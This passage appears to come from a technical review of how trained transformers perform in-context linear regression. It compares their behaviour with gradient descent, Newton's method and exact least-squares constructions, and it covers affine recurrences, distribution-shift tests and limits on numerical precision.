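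*How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang et al., 2024) proves that two layers of linear attention are enough to compute one Newton iteration for inverting a matrix. It also shows that adding ReLU layers lets the network approximate second-order methods for logistic regression, so this kind of computation is not limited to fitting linear functions.

### How fast trained transformers converge

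Fu and colleagues tested whether trained networks converge at this speed, using the setup of Garg and colleagues. They froze the network and, for each layer, trained a new linear readout to predict the answer from that layer's output. They then found how many gradient steps or Newton iterations produced errors most similar to that layer's on the same prompts.

Between layers 3 and 9, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. Gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match the same layers, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps. The last few layers essentially gave the least-squares answer.

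Fu and colleagues then made half of the input variances 100 times as large as the rest and chose new directions at random for every prompt, so no fixed preconditioner can correct for the difference. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, while the transformer still performed like 21 iterations of Newton's method, as it had on ordinary inputs.

These results are strong evidence that the network does not take one plain gradient step per layer. They are weaker evidence that it uses Newton's method. BFGS, another second-order method, matched the layers similarly, and Fu and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the network runs Newton's method. They also note that a variant of gradient descent can reach second-order rates by approximating the inverse implicitly. The trained network does not appear to use their construction, which would fit only four Newton iterations into 12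 layers.

### Ridge regression, one example at a time

Akyürek and colleagues proposed a construction that computes the exact ridge solution by adding one example at a time. The matrix to invert, XᵀX + λI, is λI plus one term xᵢxᵢᵀ for each example. Before any examples, its inverse is P = I/λ. The Sherman–Morrison formula then updates P for each new input x:

P′ = P − (P x xᵀ P) / (1 + xᵀPx)

The only division is by a single number. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) with λ = 1, P goes from 1 to 1/2 and then to 1/6, which equals 1/(1 + 1 + 4). Multiplying by Xᵀy = 10 gives a slope of 10/6, so the answer for x = 3 is 5. The correct answer is 6, but the ridge penalty shrinks the slope.

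P has d² entries, so the hidden size (the length of the residual stream) must grow with d², whereas a gradient step needs a hidden size proportional to d. The number of layers must also grow with the number of examples, because each example needs its own group of layers. A network with 16 layers could not process 40 examples in this way.

Trained networks need much less space. In the experiments of Akyürek and colleagues, a hidden size of 16 was enough for ridge-like predictions in 8 dimensions, and 32 was enough in 16 dimensions. Even counting only the independent entries of the symmetric matrix P, there are 36 and 136 in these cases, more than the hidden size. Fu and colleagues found that a hidden size of 32 was enough to match least squares in 20 dimensions. Trained networks this small are therefore unlikely to store the full inverse at one token, though they could spread it over many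 tokens as the Newton construction does.

### Which textbook method trained models resemble

Akyürek and colleagues compared their trained transformers with standard methods using two measures of agreement:

- Squared prediction difference: give both methods the same examples and a new query, and average the squared difference between their answers over many prompts.
- Implicit linear weight difference: collect each method's answers to many new queries, fit a weight vector to them by least squares, and average the squared distance between the two methods' vectors. For methods that produce a weight vector themselves, such as ridge regression, they used that vector directly.

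Their main model had 16 layers and a hidden size of 512, and they trained it on noise-free problems in 8 dimensions. On both measures, it was much closer to least squares than to nearest-neighbour averaging, ridge regression with a noticeable penalty, or gradient descent run for either one step or one pass through the examples. The squared difference from least squares was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. With fewer than eight examples, the model's predictions matched the minimum-norm solution.

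A second experiment used models trained with different amounts of noise in the outputs and different variances for the linear functions' weights. In every case, ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal penalty matched the models' predictions most closely.

On noise-free problems, one-layer models were closest to a single step of gradient descent, although the match was poor. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more layers were closest to least squares.

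Models with a few layers could produce the ridge-like stage even if they don't compute a ridge solution. They may be running an iterative method that needs more layers to finish. Stopping such a method early has a similar effect to ridge regression, because both underestimate the weights most in the directions where the inputs vary least.

Both measures compare only the methods' predictions. The Bayes-optimal predictor has the lowest possible expected error on the training task, so any network that trains well enough must make similar predictions, whatever it computes internally. The match with ridge regression under noise is therefore mainly evidence that training succeeded. The weight measure has the same problem, since one can fit a weight vector to the predictions of a network that never computes one.

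Comparisons are more informative when the candidate methods give different results, as they do in shallow models or at intermediate layers. Akyürek and colleagues use probes, covered in a later section, to look for the intermediate quantities themselves.

### When extra depth helps

Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, worked out how much each additional layer of linear attention should help. They simplified the network so that every layer has the same weights and changes only the outputs stored in the tokens. With L layers, it performs L preconditioned gradient steps. If the inputs vary equally in all directions and there is no noise, the best possible error is

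min over γ of the average of (1 − γλ/L)²ᴸ

where the average is over the eigenvalues λ of XᵀX/n, and always answering 0 gives an error of 1.

The error depends on α, the number of examples per input dimension. For one layer, the formula gives an error of 1/(1 + α). Bordelon and colleagues print (1 + α)⁻², but that does not follow from their formula. With α = 2, as in Garg and colleagues' experiment with 40 examples, the error is 0.33 for one layer and 0.19 for two, and it approaches zero as depth grows. With fewer examples than dimensions, even unlimited depth leaves an error of 1 − α, because the examples do not determine all of w. With very long prompts, one layer is enough, because XᵀX/n is then almost the same for every prompt.

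One layer is also enough for very long prompts if the inputs have the same uneven covariance Σ in every prompt. The layer learns the inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ as its preconditioner, so it fails when the covariance is different at test time. If the covariance is randomly rotated for each prompt, no fixed preconditioner works, so the model learns plain gradient descent, and more layers help even with unlimited examples.

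For this last case, Bordelon and colleagues derived a scaling law in which the error is approximately a sum of separate terms for training time, width, depth and prompt length. They assumed that the kth largest input variance is proportional to k⁻ᵛ. The depth term is then proportional to L⁻ᵝ, where L is the depth and β is larger if less of the target function lies in the low-variance directions. A model of width N can represent about N directions. The weakest of these has a variance of about N⁻ᵛ, and gradient descent needs about Nᵛ steps to learn it. The best depth for a given amount of computation therefore grows as Nᵛ. Increasing only the width or only the depth eventually stops reducing the error.

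The slow improvement with depth is partly due to the simplification. Because its layers cannot change the inputs, the model cannot learn GD++, and its predicted rate is much slower than the rate Fu and colleagues measured in a full transformer on rotated inputs. Bordelon and colleagues found that depth also helps in softmax models, but this does not show that those models run gradient descent.

Ott (2025) proved in *Context Collapse* that when two layers share the same weights and the inputs are two-dimensional, the best preconditioner only rescales the gradient if there are fewer than 15 examples, but also rotates it if there are 15 or more. Bordelon and colleagues' analysis suggests that training might miss the rotating solution, because gradient flow from zero on inputs that vary equally in every direction produces only multiples of the identity, which cannot rotate the gradient.

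### Networks trained to predict the next item

All of these networks were trained on input-output pairs, so their training directly rewarded learning from examples. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) studied training closer to a language model's. Their networks received sequences of vectors from simulated dynamical systems and had to predict each next vector. In the simplest case, each vector was a linear function of the previous one, plus noise, with a new function for every sequence. Each pair of neighbouring vectors can therefore serve as an example for regression.

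A mesa-optimiser is an optimisation procedure that a network acquires through training. The term comes from earlier work on AI safety. One linear attention layer can take a gradient step at every position in parallel if each token contains both the current vector and the previous one. Simply stacking such layers under a causal mask gives a biased method that is slower than ordinary gradient descent.

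An alternative uses most of the layers to change the query. After one gradient step from zero weights, the prediction is Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_q) times the step size. If earlier layers first replace x_q with an approximation of (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x_q, the same sum gives approximately the ridge prediction. The approximation improves with more layers.

The trained networks had developed the combined tokens that this theory requires. A linear probe recovered the previous vector almost perfectly from the first layer's output, but was much worse at recovering earlier ones. When the networks saw only part of the system's state, so that predictions required a longer history, the probe recovered about four past vectors. The result held in networks with seven softmax attention layers and MLPs. It supports the first stage of the proposed mechanism, but many other prediction methods would also need to combine neighbouring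 items.

Von Oswald and colleagues also designed a new attention layer that uses the Sherman–Morrison formula to solve the ridge problem exactly at every position. A network with one softmax layer and one such layer developed similar combined tokens. This work counters the objection that in-context learning appears only because training presents explicit regression problems. But the sequences were still synthetic. Least squares is also the standard way to estimate the rule in the fully visible linear case, so training would be expected to produce something like it.

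### Context as a change of weights

A different line of work starts from an identity that applies to much more than regression. In *Learning without training* (2025), Dherin, Munn and colleagues considered an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first weight matrix is W. Let f be the vector that enters the MLP when the model sees only the query, and g the vector that enters when it also sees the examples. Define

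ΔW = W(g − f)fᵀ / |f|²

Since fᵀf = |f|², it follows that (W + ΔW)f = Wf + W(g − f) = Wg. Removing the examples and changing the weights from W to W + ΔW therefore leaves the block's output the same. For instance, if W is the identity, f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 2), then ΔW turns f into (0, 2), and adding this to f gives g. ΔW has rank one, meaning it is a column vector times a row vector, and it is the smallest matrix that satisfies (W + ΔW)f = Wg.

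The network never computes ΔW, and its stored weights stay the same. Dherin and colleagues checked the equivalence numerically in a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the outputs agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the equivalence to every token position and to blocks with layer normalisation, and checks it in a 5-layer model. With residual connections, the equivalence also requires a change to one of the MLP's constant terms.

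Adding the examples one by one gives a sequence of weight changes, which Dherin and colleagues write as gradient descent steps. They acknowledge that this form follows algebraically from adding up changes. Any sequence of matrices can be written this way by defining the loss at each step so that its gradient equals the change at that step.

We therefore cannot tell from the identity which learning rule a network uses. The identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network, as long as f is not zero. It also holds if a recurrent network replaces the attention layer, even though in the experiments of Dherin and colleagues the weight changes settled down with more examples in the attention model but not in the recurrent one. A network that ignored the examples would satisfy it too, with ΔW = 0. To obtain an actual gradient step on the squared error, Dherin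 and colleagues had to choose particular linear attention weights, following the construction of von Oswald and colleagues.

The comparison with fine-tuning is more informative than the identity, which did not guarantee its result. The researchers trained the MLP weights of a regression model directly on the same examples. The loss fell in a similar way, and the weight changes pointed in similar directions to the implicit ones. This is evidence about that trained model.

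The implicit change ΔW also differs from a learned weight vector because it depends on the query, through both f and g, while least squares produces a single w for all queries. In a one-layer regression model, Dherin and colleagues approximated the changes for many queries with a single matrix. Its predictions for new queries improved as they fitted it to more queries, up to 100.

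## Fitting a slope and an intercept in small networks

Most of the deeper networks described so far fitted functions of many variables that pass through the origin. An affine function of one variable has only a slope and an intercept, and a short formula gives the best values for both. A small network might therefore evaluate the formula directly instead of approaching the best fit by gradient descent.

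### The formula and its one difficult step

Let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of the example inputs and outputs. Let C be their covariance, which is the average of (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ), and let V be the variance of the inputs, the average of (xᵢ − x̄)². The least-squares prediction for a query x_q is

ȳ + (C/V)(x_q − x̄)

For the examples (1, 5), (2, 8) and (3, 11), the average input is 2 and the average output is 8. The inputs differ from their average by −1, 0 and 1, and the outputs from theirs by −3, 0 and 3. This gives C = (3 + 0 + 3)/3 = 2 and V = (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3, so the slope is 2 ÷ (2/3) = 3. The prediction for the query 4 is 8 + 3 × (4 − 2) = 14. The formula has no separate term for the intercept because it measures inputs and outputs from their averages.

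Linear attention can compute the averages, which are sums over the examples, and C and V, which are sums of products. Dividing C by V is harder because linear attention only adds and multiplies, and the network can't store 1/V in its weights because V differs from prompt to prompt.

### Division by layer normalisation

Layer normalisation already lets transformers divide by a quantity computed from the prompt. It takes the vector at one token position, subtracts the mean of its entries, and divides the result by their standard deviation, usually to keep activations in a stable range. Akyürek and colleagues showed that it can also divide one chosen number by another, and used it for the single division in each Sherman–Morrison update.

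The method is to make the standard deviation depend almost entirely on the divisor. Suppose the network has to divide 4 by 2/3. It builds the vector

(2/3, 0.004, −0.004, −2/3)

in which the divisor appears at full size, once with each sign, and the number to be divided appears at a thousandth of its size. The entries average to zero. Their standard deviation is about 0.471, which is the divisor over √2, since the small entries hardly affect it. Layer normalisation turns the second entry into 0.004/0.471, or about 0.0085. Multiplying by a fixed constant, 1000/√2, gives 6, the correct answer.

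The result is approximate and gets more accurate as the second number shrinks relative to the divisor. The method divides by the divisor's absolute value, because a standard deviation is never negative. This doesn't matter for fitting a line, because the divisor is then a variance, which is never negative either.

### A two-layer network that fits a line

Hagiwara's *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (July 2026) uses this method to build a transformer that computes the least-squares line. Hagiwara's *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (November 2026) gives a more accurate version. Both papers write a model's size as TF(D, L, K), where D is the length of each token's residual stream, L the number of layers and K the number of attention heads per layer. The network is a TF(4, 2, 2) with linear attention and no MLPs.

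Each example enters as one token (1, x, y), and the query enters as (1, x_q, 0). The prompt therefore supplies the constant 1 that an affine function needs. The two layers of the November version work as follows:

- In the first layer, one head uses the constant 1 to add up the inputs and outputs of the examples, and subtracts the averages from every token. The other head does nothing.
- In the second layer, one head multiplies each token's centred input by C. The other head writes V and −V into two spare entries. Layer normalisation then divides by V, and the layer subtracts the result from the output slot.

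Layer normalisation also acts in the first layer, where it would distort the averages. To prevent this, the head writes two large entries, N and −N, where N is the number of examples. Layer normalisation then divides by nearly the same amount for every prompt of that length, and the weights can compensate for it.

On the opening example, leaving out the scaling constants, the tokens change like this:

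| Input and output at the start | After layer 1 | Output slot after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | (−1, −3) | −3 − 3 × (−1) = 0 |
| (2, 8) | (0, 0) | 0 − 3 × 0 = 0 |
| (3, 11) | (1, 3) | 3 − 3 × 1 = 0 |
| (4, 0) | (2, −8) | −8 − 3 × 2 = −14 |

Each example ends up with its error around the fitted line, which is zero for all of them here. The query's output slot started empty, so subtracting the average left −8 there, and the second layer changed it to −14. The final readout flips the sign and returns 14.

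The July network differs only in that its sums run over all the tokens, including the query, which distorts the averages. The effect is small with 50 examples but large with three. On the opening prompt, the network would take the average input to be 10/3 instead of 2 and would predict about 8.1 instead of 14. The November version fixes this with a mask that excludes the query from the sums. Unlike a causal mask, it still lets every example attend to later ones.

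### What the trained networks learned

Hagiwara then trained ten networks of this size from different random starting weights. Each prompt had 50 examples. The inputs, slopes and intercepts came from standard Gaussian distributions, and the outputs included noise with a variance of 0.04. The training target was the least-squares prediction, not the noisy output at the query. A penalty on the output weights favored networks whose answers came from only a few places.

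The best network had an average squared error of 0.000058 relative to the least-squares prediction, on a scale where always answering 0 would score about 2. To test whether the networks divided as in the construction, Hagiwara compared two quantities across 1,000 new prompts. One was 1/V, and the other was the factor by which the second layer's normalisation multiplied the query's vector. In the construction the two are proportional. Five of the ten runs show the range of results:

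| Run | Test error | Correlation with 1/V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000058 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.000090 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.000095 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.000109 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.003176 | 0.22 |

Only runs 1 and 5 had a correlation above 0.9. Runs 6 and 10 were slightly more accurate than run 5 with much lower correlations, so a network of this size can apparently fit lines very well without dividing this way. In the July experiments, two of the ten networks also had correlations above 0.9, but the most accurate one had a correlation of only 0.51, which Hagiwara took as a sign that another solution exists. The ten July networks were less accurate overall, with errors between 0.00063 and 0.00267. The missing mask probably contributed to this, although the July training also penalised the input weights.

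Hagiwara fitted the network's answers in run 1 of the November experiment with a weighted sum of nine candidate terms and a constant. The three terms of the least-squares formula, ȳ, (C/V)x_q and (C/V)x̄, had weights of 1.000, 1.000 and −1.003, and all the other weights were close to zero. This confirms that the network computes the right function, but it is little evidence of how the network does so, since it was trained to reproduce the least-squares predictions.

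Splitting the answer by token position is more informative, but part of the result follows from the architecture. Nearly all of the slope term came from the query's position. The example positions contributed an amount that stayed constant when only the query changed, as it must in any network with this mask, because the mask stops the examples from attending to the query. In the construction, the query's position also supplies all of the constant part of the answer. In the trained network, about 95% of the ȳ term and three quarters of the x̄ term came from the example positions instead. Both groups of positions also contributed extra terms, such as multiples of ȳ/V, which cancelled in the total.

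Hagiwara attributes these differences to the many sets of weights that produce the same output, and otherwise considers the construction valid. Different weights can implement the same calculation, but this explanation makes the claim hard to refute, because almost any accurate network could count as a rearranged version of the construction. The correlation in run 1 is the best evidence that the network divides by V, but it is only observational. A stronger test would be to change the normalisation factor during a run and check whether the slope changes in proportion.

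### The comparison with gradient descent

The rival explanation is gradient descent. Hagiwara compared run 1 with a version of gradient descent that starts from the correct averages and a slope of zero, leaving only the slope to find. With the best of the five step sizes tried, gradient descent had an error of 0.042642 after one step and 0.000061 after four. The trained network's error was 0.000058, about the same as that of gradient descent after four steps.

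Two layers seem too few for that many steps. Hagiwara's construction for gradient descent needs three layers for two steps, because the first layer has to subtract the averages. With this construction, a two-layer network could take only one step, but even the worst of the ten trained networks had an error 13 times lower than one step gives. This is good evidence against plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Hagiwara suggests that the network's small size may have pushed it towards the exact formula, and that larger networks might still use gradient descent.

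It is weaker evidence for exact division, because the training data hardly require it. The variance of 50 standard Gaussian inputs is nearly always close to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. The reported errors fit a step size at which each step multiplies the error in the slope by 1 − V. Four such steps replace 1/V with

1 + (1 − V) + (1 − V)² + (1 − V)³

For V = 1.2, this approximation gives 0.832, compared with the exact value of 0.833. A network could learn some approximation of this kind, using only addition and multiplication, and do well on nearly every prompt. Testing it on inputs of twice the usual size would show whether it approximates or divides exactly. V would then be around 4, where exact division gives 0.25 and the approximation gives −20. Hagiwara's test prompts came from the same distribution as the training prompts, so the reported errors cannot show which method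 the network learned.

### Affine recurrences

An affine function can also generate a sequence, if each output becomes the next input:

aₙ = c·aₙ₋₁ + d

With c = 2, d = 3 and a first term of 1, the sequence is 1, 5, 13, 29. Pairs of neighbouring terms again serve as examples, and three terms are enough to determine c and d. Each difference between neighbours is c times the one before, so c = (13 − 5)/(5 − 1) = 2, and then d = 5 − 2 × 1 = 3. Finding c also requires a division.

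Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, trained a transformer on such sequences and tried to work out its method. The model has three layers, each with an MLP and eight heads of softmax attention. Each term was a vector of 40 numbers, equivalent to 40 sequences side by side with the same c but different starting values and different d. They drew c, the starting values and the entries of d from between −2 and 2, then rescaled each sequence so that its largest vector had a length between 1 and 2. They counted errors only from the fourth term onwards, because no method can determine c and d from fewer than three terms. The trained model's mean squared error was 0.0001.

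In layer 0, the first layer, seven of the eight heads attended to the previous vector. Together they added roughly 2.1 to 2.5 times that vector to the current one. Bhargav and Gu call the result a crude estimate of the next term, which later layers refine. This makes most sense for sequences that alternate. With c = −1 and d = 4, for example, the sequence can run 1, 3, 1, 3, so the next term always equals the one before the current term. Adding 2.3 times the previous term to the current one gives 5.3 at each 3 and 7.9 at each 1. Both estimates are too high, but the larger one comes before the larger term.

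Layer 2 appears to correct the overestimate. The query-key matrices of its heads resemble the identity matrix, so each position attends most to vectors similar to its own. The output-value matrices resemble a negative identity, so the heads subtract the vectors they attend to. Bhargav and Gu call these negative similarity heads. When they replaced the query-key matrix in five of these heads with a random approximation of the identity, the error stayed at 0.0001. This supports their description of where the heads attend. However, the error would also have stayed the same if these heads were unnecessary, and they report an ablation only for layer 1.

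### Whether this explains how the model finds c and d

The account does not include a step that recovers c or d. Eliminating d from the recurrence shows what is missing:

aₙ₊₁ = (1 + c)·aₙ − c·aₙ₋₁

In the example, 3 × 13 − 2 × 5 = 29. The correct weight on the previous term is −c, which can be anything from −2 to 2. Layer 0 adds about the same positive multiple of the previous term for every value of c.

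The sequences 1, 5, 13 and −3, 5, 13 differ only in their first term, but the next term is 29 in the first and 21 in the second, where c = 1 and d = 8. With a multiplier of 2.3, the estimate from layer 0 is 13 + 2.3 × 5 = 24.5 for both. The rest of the network must then use the first term to add 4.5 for the first sequence and subtract 3.5 for the second.

The heads in layer 2 could supply part of the difference. They compare whole vectors, and the pattern of similarities depends on c. In an alternating sequence, each position attends to every second vector, while other sequences produce a different pattern. But Bhargav and Gu present their two-step account as a conjecture. They do not show that subtracting similar vectors gives the right correction for each value of c, or compare the account's predictions with the model's.

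Given Bhargav and Gu's own measurements, the model could well use another mechanism. It embeds each 40-number input in a residual stream of 128 numbers, so most of the stream lies outside the space that the inputs occupy. The part of layer 0's attention output that falls outside this space has 84% of the length of the whole output, and the copying account does not explain its purpose. The MLPs, which could help with multiplication or division, pushed the output in the correct direction at the last few positions of a sequence, but Bhargav and Gu did not work out what the MLPs compute.

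Layer 1 is another candidate. Most of its heads attend to the second vector in the sequence and have almost no direct effect on the output. When Bhargav and Gu replaced the outputs of these heads with their averages, the error rose from 0.0001 to 0.0002. They conclude that the heads mostly add a constant and are "comparatively less useful". But if the heads only added a constant, this replacement would not have changed the error. The increase suggests that layer 1 carries information about the particular sequence, which layer 2 or the MLPs may then use. Because the errors are given to only one significant digit, the true ratio between them could be anywhere from just over 1 to about 5.

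*How do Transformers perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (2024) provides a useful standard for explanations of this kind. It defines a model as learning a recurrence in context if the model predicts in two stages, first estimating the unknown coefficients from the sequence and then applying them. Bhargav and Gu describe something like the second stage but not the first.

### Recurrences on remainders

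A network may not need to estimate the coefficients. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on affine recurrences that keep only the remainder after division by a fixed number m, the modulus. Computers use such sequences to generate numbers that look random. A transformer with one layer and one attention head could predict sequences with values of c and d that were absent from training.

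The model used a regularity that ordinary affine sequences lack. For example, with m = 16, c = 5 and d = 3, the sequence starting from 1 is 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9. The remainders after division by 4 are 1, 0, 3, 2, 1, 0, 3, 2, 1, which repeat every four steps. When m is a power of two, the next number has the same last k binary digits as the number 2ᵏ steps before it, so the model only has to work out the other digits. Tao and colleagues found that accuracy jumped at positions 2, 4, 8 and so on, as this method predicts. When the modulus was also new, the models needed at least three layers and first estimated the modulus from the sequence.

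*Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a kind that the affine-recurrence study lacks. In its sequences, each number is a weighted sum of the previous two, modulo 127. Affine recurrences can also be written this way, as the equation without d shows. A two-layer model learned ten rules when a label in the sequence named the rule for each step, but only two when it had to infer the rule from the numbers. This suggests that identifying the rule is harder for these networks than applying it.

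To find out which terms the models used, the researchers replaced the early part of each sequence with random numbers and kept a short final stretch that followed one rule. The models continued the recent rule with at least 98% accuracy, so they did not depend on the earlier terms. A probe could identify which of two rules applied from the second layer of two-layer models, but it did little better than chance on one-layer models, which still learned to predict the sequences, though more slowly. So if a probe for c failed on Bhargav and Gu's model, that would not prove that the model does not use c. A more direct test would be to change only the first term, for example from 1, 5, 13 to −3, 5, 13, and trace where the activations begin to differ in a way that affects the answer.

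Chen and colleagues had an easier problem in one respect, because their models chose among a few rules from training, whereas Bhargav and Gu's model had to handle values of c and d that were absent from its training data.

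## What happens on inputs unlike the training data

On prompts like those in training, trained networks closely match the predictions of least squares, but so must any other method that predicts well there. Testing a network under distribution shift, with inputs or functions drawn differently from those in training, can distinguish between these methods. The least-squares formula works for any inputs and any weights, so a network that runs it should too. Failures on unfamiliar prompts are therefore evidence against the idea that the network runs least squares.

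Gradient descent should pass some of these tests and fail others. After any fixed number of steps from w = 0, its prediction is proportional to the outputs in the prompt. If the true weights are ten times as large, so are the outputs, the prediction and its error, and the squared error is exactly 100 times as large. Least squares and ridge regression with a fixed penalty have the same property.

Larger inputs, unlike larger outputs, can make gradient descent with a fixed step size diverge. Each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector of XᵀX by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the eigenvalue, which grows with the square of the inputs. When the inputs are three times as large, λ is nine times as large and a factor of 0.5 becomes −3.5, so the error grows with every step instead of shrinking. If a transformer fails on large inputs, that is therefore evidence against least squares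 but not against gradient descent with a fixed step size, while a failure on large outputs is evidence against both.

### Directions missing from training

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, used the setup of Garg and colleagues with 20-dimensional inputs. They trained one model on inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace, then tested it on inputs from the 10-dimensional subspace at right angles to the first and on inputs that varied in all 20 dimensions. The model did well on new prompts with inputs from the training subspace, but its error was far higher on the other two kinds, while least squares handled all three.

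Hill and colleagues tested whether the model fitted only the familiar part of each input and ignored the rest. They ran least squares on inputs with the unfamiliar part removed, and the model's errors did not match this baseline either.

This experiment is a weak test of what the later layers compute. If the training inputs never vary along some direction, training provides almost no information about how to embed that direction, so the embedding map's weights for it stay close to their random starting values. Even a perfect regression algorithm in the later layers would then receive the wrong inputs.

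A second experiment avoids this problem. Hill and colleagues trained a model on inputs in all 20 dimensions but drew the weight vectors from a 10-dimensional subspace, then tested it on weight vectors at right angles to that subspace. The inputs and outputs, taken separately, had the same distributions as in training, and only the rule connecting them was new. The model failed again, which is evidence against it using either least squares or plain gradient descent.

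Preconditioned gradient descent could fail in the same way. If the training weight vectors all lie in a subspace, steps in other directions only add error, so the best preconditioner removes them. Two further results fit this explanation. Hill and colleagues recovered the implied weight vector from a model's predictions and found that its component inside the training subspace had an average length of 0.35, compared with 0.04 for the component outside. They also trained models on weights from subspaces of 5 and 15 dimensions. The error levelled off after about as many examples as the subspace had dimensions, whereas ordinary least squares always needs 20 examples.

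Hill and colleagues also multiplied the inputs by factors from 0.5 to 10. The error of a model trained at one scale grew rapidly as the inputs moved away from that scale, while least squares and ridge regression were almost unaffected. Training on inputs at one, two and three times the usual size greatly reduced this growth in error. As explained above, gradient descent with a fixed step size would also perform poorly on larger inputs.

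### A signature in the residual stream

Hill and colleagues then compared the network's activations on familiar and unfamiliar prompts. For each prompt, they collected the residual stream vectors at the input positions just before the final readout. They used a singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of these vectors' length. On familiar prompts, two directions dominated, and they were almost the same every time. On unfamiliar prompts, the vectors spread over more directions, which changed from prompt to prompt. Hill and colleagues call the two stable directions a spectral signature.

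The researchers measured how well each prompt's top two directions matched a reference pair, and set a range intended to contain 95% of familiar prompts. For the model trained on inputs from only some directions, 94% of familiar prompts fell within the range, compared with 19% of prompts from the subspace at right angles to those directions. For a model trained on all directions, the figures were 91% and 93%. Prompts with a closer match also had lower errors.

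That correlation was computed over familiar and unfamiliar prompts together, so the difference between the two groups could alone produce it. The signature is also weak evidence about which algorithm the network uses. The readout multiplies the final vector by one fixed vector, so a network that has learned the task is likely to place its answer along a fixed direction, whatever algorithm it uses.

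The other directions still seem to matter for precision. Keeping only the two stable directions changed the unrestricted model's predictions by a mean squared difference of 0.09. This is about 0.5% of the output variance, but roughly seven times the error of Garg and colleagues' similar model with 40 examples. The signature is therefore more useful as a warning that a prompt is unfamiliar than as evidence about the method.

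### Outputs beyond the familiar range

Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, studied affine functions of one variable, ax + b, in more than 30 small transformers. In the main experiments, they drew a, b and the inputs from standard Gaussian distributions. They then tested the models with the same kind of inputs but larger a and b. The table gives the average squared error, leaving out the first two predictions in each prompt:

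| Standard deviation of a and b | 1 layer, 1 head | 12 layers, 8 heads | 18 layers, 8 heads | Average of 3 nearest examples | Always answering 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.03 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 19.22 |
| 5 | 26.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1.09 | 52.23 |
| 10 | 153.2 | 73.5 | 64.6 | 4.01 | 199.31 |

With a standard deviation of 10, averaging the outputs of the three nearest examples was far more accurate than the best transformer. The table also rules out any method whose predictions are proportional to the outputs. The 18-layer model's error at a standard deviation of 1 rounds to 0.0, so it was below 0.05. With such a method, the error would have increased 100-fold, to at most 5, but it rose to 64.6. This is stronger evidence against gradient descent than the tests with larger inputs provide.

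The predictions also stopped growing at certain limits, which Naim and colleagues call boundary values. They trained some models with a, b and x drawn uniformly from −5 to 5, so no output could exceed 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. On the function 9x, their largest model was roughly correct when the true output lay between −30 and 30. Beyond that range, it gave nearly constant answers close to 30 or −30. Further out, its predictions became erratic.

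Naim and colleagues conjecture that the models memorise the largest and smallest outputs from training. Layer normalisation may be a simpler explanation. GPT-2 normalises each token's vector before every attention layer and again before the final readout. If these models do the same, the tokens for outputs 100 and 50 become nearly the same vector, because normalisation removes most of the difference in length. The final normalisation would also limit the answer to a maximum that depends on the readout weights, and training would only need to raise this maximum far enough to cover the training outputs.

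Naim and colleagues suggest that the models store many input-output pairs from training instead of performing regression. Given a query, a model would start from the stored output of a nearby input, then adjust the mapping to fit the examples in the prompt. More heads and layers would provide more storage, and prompts far outside the training range would have no close match. Naim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully shown that transformers do this.

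The hypothesis explains the limits, but it does not define closeness precisely enough to predict the error on a given prompt. The results on 9x are also hard to explain this way, because no slope in that model's training data exceeded 5. If the model can adjust stored functions to fit a slope of 9, it is doing something close to regression.

Naim and colleagues found that training on wider ranges moved the limits outwards but made the models less accurate on small numbers. They see this as a dilemma between generality and precision. Part of the trade-off may come from the squared-error training loss. If a and x have a standard deviation of 100, typical outputs are around 10,000, and a 0.1% error is 10. Even large relative errors on outputs near 1 then add little to the loss. Measuring errors relative to the size of the outputs might weaken the trade-off.

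### How precise the answers can get

Trained transformers are much less precise than least squares, which gives exact answers on noise-free prompts with enough examples. In *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues reported that the transformers' mean squared error levelled off at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent.

In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) trained deeper models on 20 examples in five dimensions. At first, the error fell faster with depth than it does with steps of gradient descent, much as Fu and colleagues had found. But doubling the depth from 32 to 64 layers made little difference, and the best squared error was around 10⁻⁸, or a typical error of 0.0001 on outputs of about 2. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but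 gradient descent kept improving until its squared error was almost a million times smaller.

The team also tested a 12-layer model on linear functions whose weights, and therefore outputs, were ten times their usual size. The mean squared error rose by a factor of 10⁸. It would have risen by a factor of only 100 if the model's predictions had scaled in proportion to the outputs. They did not, which agrees with the results of Naim and colleagues in a different setting.

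Liu and colleagues trace part of the imprecision to multiplication, which gradient descent needs to combine inputs with errors. They trained transformers on separate pieces of the calculation. Two layers were enough to learn linear maps and copying between positions with an error of 10⁻⁸, but even eight layers only reached 10⁻⁶ on entry-by-entry multiplication. They also proved that a single softmax attention head cannot square its inputs exactly for all possible values, though the proof doesn't rule out close approximations over a limited range.

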